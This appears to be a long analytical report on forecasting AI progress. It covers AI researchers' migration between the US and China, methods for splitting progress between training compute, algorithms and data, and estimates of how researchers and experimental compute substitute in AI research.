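Higher retention in China could mean that people are leaving America or that fewer are going there. Separating the two requires following the same people over time. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and had been at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true rate of staying could plausibly be between 79 and 92 percent, but even the low end rules out a mass departure from this group. The change in the shares is therefore probably due more to fewer people coming to America than to people leaving.

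One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. He counts the same as everyone else in the sample, at one percent.

Sheehan and Zhuang's study is better evidence on how many researchers leave the United States than the Hoover Institution's DeepSeek study, which appears to conflict with it. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people in America. The Hoover team, Johnston and Zegart, started from people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so a high share in China was almost guaranteed. They found that 70.3 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country had ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States had also gone back, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they would.

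The DeepSeek study is more informative about where a strong research team can come from. Zegart and Johnston mapped each author's full history of institutions, not just their affiliation at one point in time. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers, including training, at Chinese institutions. Another 85 had no known affiliation, so the share among all 356 could be between 41 and 65 percent.

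The Key Team looks more international, since only ten of its 31 members belong to the China-only group. Yet The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. Both findings can be true because the two groups may not contain the same people, and a year abroad as a visitor or an intern creates a foreign affiliation without a degree. In the 2025 edition, 63 percent of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

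### A tracker with the wrong numbers

In June 2026 The Indian Express reported very different figures, which it attributed to MacroPolo's latest tracker. It said that 72 percent of top researchers educated in China worked in the United States and only 11 percent worked in China, down from 16 percent in 2019. The figures match those on an unsigned web page that uses MacroPolo's title, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, and is labeled version 3.0. MacroPolo had closed before the article appeared, and its own site lists an edition called *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

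The figures also contradict the genuine series, in which Chinese retention was 37 percent in 2019 and has risen ever since. The page labels its data as coming from 2025 conferences, but two of the three took place in 2024. The newspaper's percentages for the destinations of researchers educated in India add up to 145. Forecasters should leave these numbers out.

### Who is missing, and how old the information is

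The researchers who matter most for frontier progress are among the most likely to be missing from a conference sample. The Economist points out that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier companies, while Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion and China's open-source culture may encourage publication. Suppose a country has 1,000 university researchers and 1,000 company researchers, and half of each group publish. If the number in companies then doubles but only one in ten of them publishes, the conference count falls from 1,000 to 700 even though the country has gained 1,000 researchers.

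According to Hindustan Times, Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, though they think this changes the direction of the results only for Europe. The sample also includes only people with well-organised online profiles. A larger sample would reduce random error but would not correct either bias. Their ranking of institutions put Google first in 2022 and Peking University first in 2025. The change could reflect a shift in talent, a decline in publishing at Google, or both.

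The limited data on the companies' staff does not match the conference data well. Fifteen percent of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, while, according to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" were from China. The 35 percent figure for American NeurIPS authors lies between the two and would be a poor estimate for either company.

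A boycott may distort the next sample. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions, then withdrew the rule four days later. By then, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Chinese professional bodies had cut off funding for attendance and called for a boycott. If Chinese authors stay away, China's share of the sample will fall even if no researchers have moved.

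Even accurate location data can reflect decisions made years earlier. Someone who published at NeurIPS 2025 as a final-year doctoral student may have chosen a country in 2019 or 2020, and an established professor may have chosen one decades ago. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which groups researchers by the year of their doctorate, puts the typical delay before a return to China at seven to ten years. An analyst looking for the effect of a 2025 visa rule among NeurIPS 2025 authors would therefore probably find very little, even if the effect eventually proved large. Records of dated moves are more current. For example, Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) covers the AI workforce between April 2024 and September 2025.

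## Splitting progress between compute and better algorithms

Analysts can use a measure of capability and data on training compute over time to divide past progress between using more compute and using it better. They cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so most treat it as the progress that increased compute does not explain, regardless of who or what produced the improvement.

### Growth accounting and the residual

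An analyst first estimates how much capability rises when training compute grows and the algorithms stay the same. The analyst divides the yearly gain in capability by that slope to get the growth in effective compute, then subtracts the growth in training compute and calls the rest algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the economic growth left after subtracting the growth of capital and labour. Economists usually interpret that residual as technology, but it also includes every error in the other terms.

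Take Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 ECI points a year. Suppose that 6.5 points correspond to one natural-log unit of effective compute, meaning an increase by a factor of about 2.72, and that training compute grows 5-fold a year. Then the growth rates, in log units a year, are

effective compute: 14 ÷ 6.5 = 2.15

training compute: ln 5 = 1.61

algorithmic efficiency: 2.15 − 1.61 = 0.54

Since e^0.54 is about 1.7, algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Compute accounts for three quarters of the progress, or 10.5 of the 14 points, and better algorithms account for the other 3.5.

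The slope of 6.5 is an assumption, and a modest change to it has a large effect on the estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table shows the growth that the same 14 points imply under different assumptions.

| ECI points per log unit | Compute grows 5-fold | Compute grows 2.5-fold | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 6.5 | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 8.6-fold |
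| 5 | 3.3-fold | 6.6-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 | 6.6-fold | 13-fold | 33-fold |

Growth of 2.5-fold matches recent chip sales. Zero growth is more plausible than it sounds. Anson Ho writes in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The earlier record suggests that a slope of 6.5 points per log unit is too steep. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. If their training compute grew 5-fold a year, a slope of 6.5 would imply that algorithmic efficiency halved every year, which is implausible. Unless efficiency fell, the slope was at most about 3.7. A slope of 3.7 would put recent efficiency growth at more than 8-fold a year. An estimate of 1.7-fold a year therefore seems low, but the earlier record doesn't establish the higher figure because reinforcement learning may have changed the slope since 2024.

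### Why published estimates disagree

The estimate that forecasters have used most comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and related each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and its publication date. In their equation, better algorithms multiply the parameters and the data by factors that grow at a constant rate. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly 3-fold a year.

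Later estimates are mostly higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives one of the highest, based on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Rerunning the analysis without some disputed models still gave a 44-fold reduction per year. Ho's essay lists these estimates with 80 or 95 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Interval |
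|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study excluded post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model, while Ho's 10-fold guess includes it. Ho also lists an estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

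Another part comes from measuring progress at a fixed capability level instead of at the frontier. Developers often distil later small models from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. Gains like this reduce the compute needed to match existing models but don't necessarily help anyone train a better frontier model.

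The fixed-level method also relies on very few models. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that difference to a full year gives a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency. When Ho and colleagues instead compared models with similar compute budgets, they got gains of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, although the whole frontier was rising by only 0.55.

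Statistical models like the one from 2024 have a different weakness, because they assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimates. If developers with better algorithms tend to train on less data, AI models with small datasets perform surprisingly well. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the statistical model attributes too much progress to the passage of time. If developers with better algorithms tend to use more data, the error is reversed.

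Whitfill compared the fitted effect of data with experiments that hold algorithms fixed and made a first-pass estimate that the fitted rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. This correction would reduce the 2024 study's estimate of efficiency growth from nearly 3-fold a year to about 12 percent a year. That seems too low to explain how much small models have improved. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the same training compute. Ho estimates that this implies 2- to 5-fold growth a year.

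### The order of subtraction

Effective compute is easy to split between algorithms and training compute if the two multiply, because their logarithms add. An improvement in a model's error rate is harder to split. Suppose the error is 64 ÷ √(A × T), where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A rises from 1 to 4 and T rises from 1 to 16, the error falls from 64 to 8.

If the analyst raises compute first, the error falls by 48 and better algorithms then reduce it by only 8, so compute gets 86 percent of the credit. If the analyst starts with algorithms, algorithms reduce the error by 32 and compute by 24, so compute gets 43 percent. Each input gets more credit when it comes first because there is more error left to remove.

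The Shapley method, from cooperative game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In this example, compute gets (48 + 24) ÷ 2 = 36 of the 56 points, or 64 percent. The average is a fair way to share the credit, but it doesn't predict what would have happened without one of the inputs.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this method for image recognition and found that algorithms had contributed about as much as compute. Ho and colleagues applied it to language models, dividing the improvement among four factors: more parameters, more data, and more efficient use of each. Scaling up parameters and data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement across their comparisons, including 81 percent between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 and 93 percent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

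On a logarithmic scale, the same study gives compute a smaller share of progress, a little under 60 percent. Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 22,000-fold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation from the yearly trend, and no gain that large was observed in the study's data.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues used a different kind of regression to explain the MMLU-Pro scores of their 809 models. For each model they fitted

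log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + date effect + developer effect + remainder

The date effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures what a company does better than others, such as curating data. Dividing either effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. The date effect for the last period is 0.69, which gives the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency.

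They also use the Shapley method, but to split the variation among models instead of the change between two of them. The order in which variables enter the regression matters because newer models also tend to have more compute, so the first variable explains some of the variation that the other could have explained.

The best-known result from Mertens and colleagues is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. They compared the highest-scoring early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the highest-scoring late one, GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. Extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and OpenAI's developer effect by 0.3. The remainder lowered them by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate,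 and if the model used a tenth of that amount, the contribution of compute would fall to 2.1. Compute was still the largest factor when they left out models with compute estimates from the same source.

The bigger problem is that the comparison starts from Llama 2 70B. It was the best early model in the dataset, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months before it. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and the later model, which came out 19 months after it. At the usual growth rate of 5-fold a year, the frontier's training compute would have risen only about 13-fold in that time. Under the same regression, a 13-fold increase would have added about 0.9 to the log-odds, against 0.7 from shared progress, so the split would be much closer to even.

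The 7.5-fold gain also varies with which models are included. Over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, it implies efficiency growth of about 3.4-fold a year. The coefficients for major developers alone imply 1.6-fold a year, and those for the larger half of the major developers' models imply 11-fold. These subsamples are small and the estimates imprecise, but they span most of the range of published figures. The statistical model that implies the fastest efficiency growth also has the weakest effect of compute, as in the ECI example.

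Below the frontier, better methods matter much more. Google's Flan UL2 passed a score of 15 percent, corrected for guessing, in January 2023. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed the same score with a fiftieth of the training compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to the saving. With small developers included, the compute needed for that score falls 8,000-fold. Some of the saving may come from distillation, which can be counted among a developer's own methods.

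Even models from the same company vary widely in compute efficiency. After the regression controls for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. A comparison between two frontier models can therefore depend heavily on which two the analyst picks.

### Gains that appear only at scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho finds it hard to believe that new algorithms explain the whole difference, because the two designs have a lot in common.

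Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains experimentally. They trained small transformers and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the method for encoding word order or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training). For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

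The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to transformers, would have given a 21.7-fold gain if the individual gains multiplied, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers (programs that divide text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

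Gundlach and colleagues then trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" one without the main improvements since 2017, and an LSTM. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.093, 0.089 and 0.067. At those rates, halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern transformer, 2,400 times for the retro one and 31,000 times for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with scale, as in the figures Ho cites from an earlier version of the study. The improvements since 2017 reduce the compute needed by nearly the same factor at every size.

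The other scale-dependent gain they identified came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with growing budgets to put most of the extra compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two rules give similar results at moderate scales, but Kaplan's wastes more compute as budgets grow.

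Extrapolating to typical 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by a factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply efficiency by about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

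Progress can't be split cleanly between algorithms and compute when an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at today's scale and 100 times as efficient when its developer uses 10,000 times more compute. To match the new model at the larger scale, the old design would need a million times today's compute. If the analyst switches designs first, a factor of 10 is attributed to the new algorithm and 100,000 to compute. If the analyst adds compute first, 10,000 is attributed to compute and 100 to the algorithm. Even on a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share is 17 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. The extra factor of 10 requires both the new design and the added compute, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary.

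The choice of baseline can also make algorithms appear to improve every year when no new algorithm has been introduced. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year on a growing budget. Its efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author says they are not an expert in training language models, concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind.

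The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. The largest transformers had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent while holding the fit fixed at the low end of their measurements, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence conclusive that algorithms and compute do not simply multiply, while Ho finds it suggestive but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

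Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which mixture-of-experts designs cut compute by a factor of 7 or 20 at larger scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which ran to 2025, Forethought compares a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold with a gain of only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain still comes from the single switch to transformers. A forecaster who assumes that compute will stop growing therefore can't just extend the historical rate of algorithmic progress. New algorithms might do better at a fixed scale than the old ones did, but the historical trend is poor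 evidence that they will.

### How much of the residual is better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that analysts should split progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its design and training methods are nearly the same as those of Meta's Llama 2, but it performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to a larger dataset that contains many more examples of the mathematics, code and exam-style questions that benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam. Llama 2 may well do better on subjects that benchmarks don't test, such as obscure internet forums.

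Millidge says that his view rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

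The 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from models don't multiply either. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han measure a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 92 percent of the joint gain if it gets credit first and about 52 percent if models do. Data contributes more in both cases, but how much more depends on the order.

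Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better data could account for a gain of only about 3-fold, based on other people's comparisons of web datasets. Their own experiments could not measure the effect of better data because every model trained on the same text. Loss on a fixed sample of web pages is also a poor measure of how useful training data is for answering exam questions. Estimates of 3-fold and 12-fold could both be right for different outcomes. An analyst who uses a benchmark index such as the ECI should expect a larger contribution from data than one who uses loss, but part of that contribution may not carry over to work that the benchmarks don't cover.

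Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design improvements also made it possible to train large models without the run breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. On the other hand, the experiment left out text written by paid experts, synthetic data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Frontier companies spend billions of dollars on these.

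The distinction affects forecasts because the two sources of progress may run out at different times. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better filtering of a fixed archive can produce only limited gains. Further gains from data would require new material, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much a given amount of new material reduces the training compute needed.

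## Splitting algorithmic progress between researchers and experiments

Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved don't show how much of the improvement depended on researchers and how much on the experiments they could run. To separate the two, analysts first estimate how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to total research effort, then how much researchers and experiments each contribute to that effort. The historical record is fairly informative about the first step, but there is very little evidence on the second.

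### The return to research

An analyst can calculate the return to research (λ ÷ β in the idea equation) from two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately:

return to research = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked this out for OpenAI from November 2022, when the company released ChatGPT. They put the yearly growth of its compute spending at 1.3 log units (3.7-fold), of its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (3-fold). Compute gets a weight of two thirds in research effort and staff one third, which gives

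growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

return to research = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

Doubling research effort would therefore eventually raise efficiency by a little less than a factor of two. This result is at least as uncertain as the estimate of efficiency growth behind it. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, as Ho later guessed, the return would be 2.0.

The ratio is accurate only if efficiency has been growing steadily. Suppose the true return is one (λ and β both equal one) and effort has been doubling every year. If effort then starts quadrupling every year, efficiency at first keeps doubling, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives 0.5. A year later the ratio is 0.8. Companies have sharply increased the compute they use for AI assistants, so recent data may make the return look too low in the same way.

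Leaving out inputs that grow slowly has the opposite effect. Language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers often draw on academic papers. Ho and Whitfill expect that adding academia would lower the measured growth of inputs and so raise the estimated return, because academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. When they used the number of published papers as the input instead, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above one, with very wide intervals.

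An analyst can also measure growth in research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly but wages do not.

Even a well-measured return may be a poor guide to very large changes. Jones built the model for whole economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. In the model, an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress within minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

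### Cost shares as weights

The two-thirds weight on compute comes from OpenAI's budget. Like Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent for labour, it relies on the rule that an input's share of costs equals its elasticity. To see why this rule can hold, suppose a company spends $100 million on research, with $33 million going to staff and $67 million to compute. If the last dollar spent on compute added more research effort than the last dollar spent on staff, the company could get more effort for the same money by moving some of its budget to compute. It should keep doing so until the last dollar adds the same amount in both uses. One percent more compute costs about twice as much as one percent more staff, so at that point it must also add about twice as much research effort. If one percent more of both inputs adds one percent to effort, the elasticities are 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff,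 the same as their cost shares.

OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 percent of the total. Ho and Whitfill put the share at about 75 percent when they count only research staff, include pay in company shares and use a broader definition of research spending. Their estimate of two thirds is the average of the two figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar, older estimate from 2024 by Ben Cottier and colleagues, who found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That estimate covers models from several years ago, and it measures the cost of developing particular models rather than a company's whole research budget.

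These weights are less settled than the agreement suggests. The time-horizon forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also used an estimate for OpenAI, but it gave researchers two thirds of the weight, while Ho and Whitfill gave them one third. If half the researchers left and compute stayed the same, effort would fall by 37 percent with the forecast's weights and by 21 percent with Ho and Whitfill's.

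The cost-share rule fails when a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage, an extra dollar of compute might be worth far more than an extra dollar of pay, but the company can't get more chips. Compute's cost share then understates its elasticity. Researchers' cost share can understate theirs in the same way if a fast-growing company has the money to hire more people but not enough managers to train them. Budgets can also include spending for other purposes, such as chips a company buys now because it expects to need them for customers later.

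Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares remain informative when a company makes mistakes, because they reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input. Those beliefs may well be more accurate than an outsider's. But even if managers made no mistakes, cost shares would describe only the effects of small changes to the company's current mix of staff and compute.

### How easily one input replaces the other

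For a large change, forecasters also need the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The usual formula for combining the two inputs is

R = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L is the number of researchers and E is experimental compute, both relative to today's level, and w is the weight on researchers. When σ equals one, the formula becomes L^w × E^(1−w), the version with fixed elasticities that Ho and Whitfill used. When σ is zero, effort equals whichever input is smaller, so increasing the larger one adds nothing.

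The table gives research effort as a percentage of today's when the two inputs have equal weights and only one of them changes.

| σ | Input cut by a tenth | Cut by half | Cut to a tenth | Raised tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 95% | 73% | 46% | 461% |
| 1 | 95% | 71% | 32% | 316% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 59% | 12% | 119% |
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |

In one entry, σ is 0.2, so ρ is −4, and 0.1 to the power −4 is 10,000. The average of 10,000 and 1 is 5,000.5, and raising that to the power −¼ gives 0.12.

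The first three rows barely differ when an input falls by a tenth, so researchers can learn almost nothing about σ from the small fluctuations of an ordinary year. But after a severe cut, a company keeps between an eighth and nearly half of its research effort, depending on which of the three values of σ is correct.

Inputs with a σ below one are called complements, but forecasters also need to know how far below one σ is. If σ is 0.2, unlimited researchers would raise effort by only 19 percent. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold, even without more compute. Epoch AI researchers whom Davidson quotes knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

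### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt with data from frontier companies. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, a total of 27 company-years. Their method relies on changes in prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with experiments will buy much more compute per employee, whereas one that can't will hardly change its mix. If companies minimise their costs,

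ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The constant can differ between companies, which controls for lasting differences in their productivity. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after Whitfill and Wu allowed for uncertainty in the data. At the estimated value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee, so the two inputs replace each other easily.

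Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model rather than the amount of compute. As frontier models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. They count these experiments by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more frontier-scale experiments, and vice versa.

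An invented example shows how the same facts can produce both answers. Over a few years, wages stay flat, the price of compute halves, and frontier training runs become four times as large. In response, a company quadruples its research compute per employee. Measured in raw compute, the price relative to wages halves while the amount per employee quadruples, so σ is 2. But a frontier-scale experiment now costs twice as much, because it needs four times the compute at half the price. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, so σ is 0.

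Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row is meant to remove cases where a third factor, such as a rise in researchers' productivity, increased both their pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but this is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0.89, which implies that raw compute and researchers are mild complements. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is compatible with a σ of one but not with anything close to 2.58.

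The data are weak too. The headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and don't separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements provided reliable figures for average pay in some years, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They took compute prices from cloud providers' rental rates and partly guessed which chips each company used.

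Research compute is the weakest data series. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, a ratio 27 times higher. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, because it shifts every observation by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong.

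The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, as the source of the research compute figures and as a control variable. The regression explains 98 percent of the variation, but this very close fit is partly a result of that overlap.

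Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. In favour of frontier experiments, they argue that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer. Compute per researcher has also grown by orders of magnitude. If raw compute and researchers were strong complements, a lack of researchers should have made most of the extra compute useless long ago. This counts against a low σ for raw compute but not against one for frontier experiments, because larger models have absorbed much of the extra compute.

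Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Apart from the data, their main reason is that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of the final training run. That depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments.

### What parallel trends can and cannot reveal

Better records would not remove the underlying problem, which is that staff and compute have grown at similar rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when two explanatory variables move together:

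effective number of observations = actual number × (1 − correlation²)

They apply it to the US economy from 1948 to 2014, where the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974. The 67 annual observations are worth about three for estimating λ and β separately. The same rule applies to two inputs, so if staff and experimental compute were as closely correlated at the four AI companies, 27 company-years would be worth between one and two observations.

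The return to research is much less affected, because it depends only on the ratio of λ to β. In the US economy, productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues' full statistical model gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. For AI, the overall return also depends fairly little on how research effort is split between compute and staff. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, it is 0.85 if effort is all compute and 1.29 if it is all staff.

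Erdil and colleagues get the small standard error on their American estimate only by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that more research effort produces faster progress. Without this assumption, they cannot reject a λ of zero, so the data provide only weak evidence that their measure of research inputs affected productivity at all. Most people have good reasons to believe that research matters, but those reasons come from outside the data. An analyst who fits the same model to a decade of AI progress will probably need to rely on outside reasons even more.

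### Chess engines and the NanoGPT speedrun

Progress in some areas of software is much better documented than progress in frontier AI. Developers have frequently updated the open-source chess engine Stockfish since 2013, and its playing strength at each date is known. Erdil and colleagues convert gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into efficiency gains by comparing them with the gains from faster hardware. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 Elo points.

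This gives them a detailed series instead of a single average growth rate. The series jumps in 2020, when developers added neural networks to the engine. An uneven record is more useful than two smooth trends because the timing of changes contains information. But it is still hard to decide what to count as an input. An analyst could count only people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The first group can grow much faster than the second while a field is young, so counting only that group would give a lower estimated return. A count of people would also miss any growth in the computing power available for experiments.

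The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to frontier AI. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, over 82 records. In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work this had taken. Two leading contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also used an AI model to estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions. METR then raised those estimates to match the contributors' reports and settled on 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

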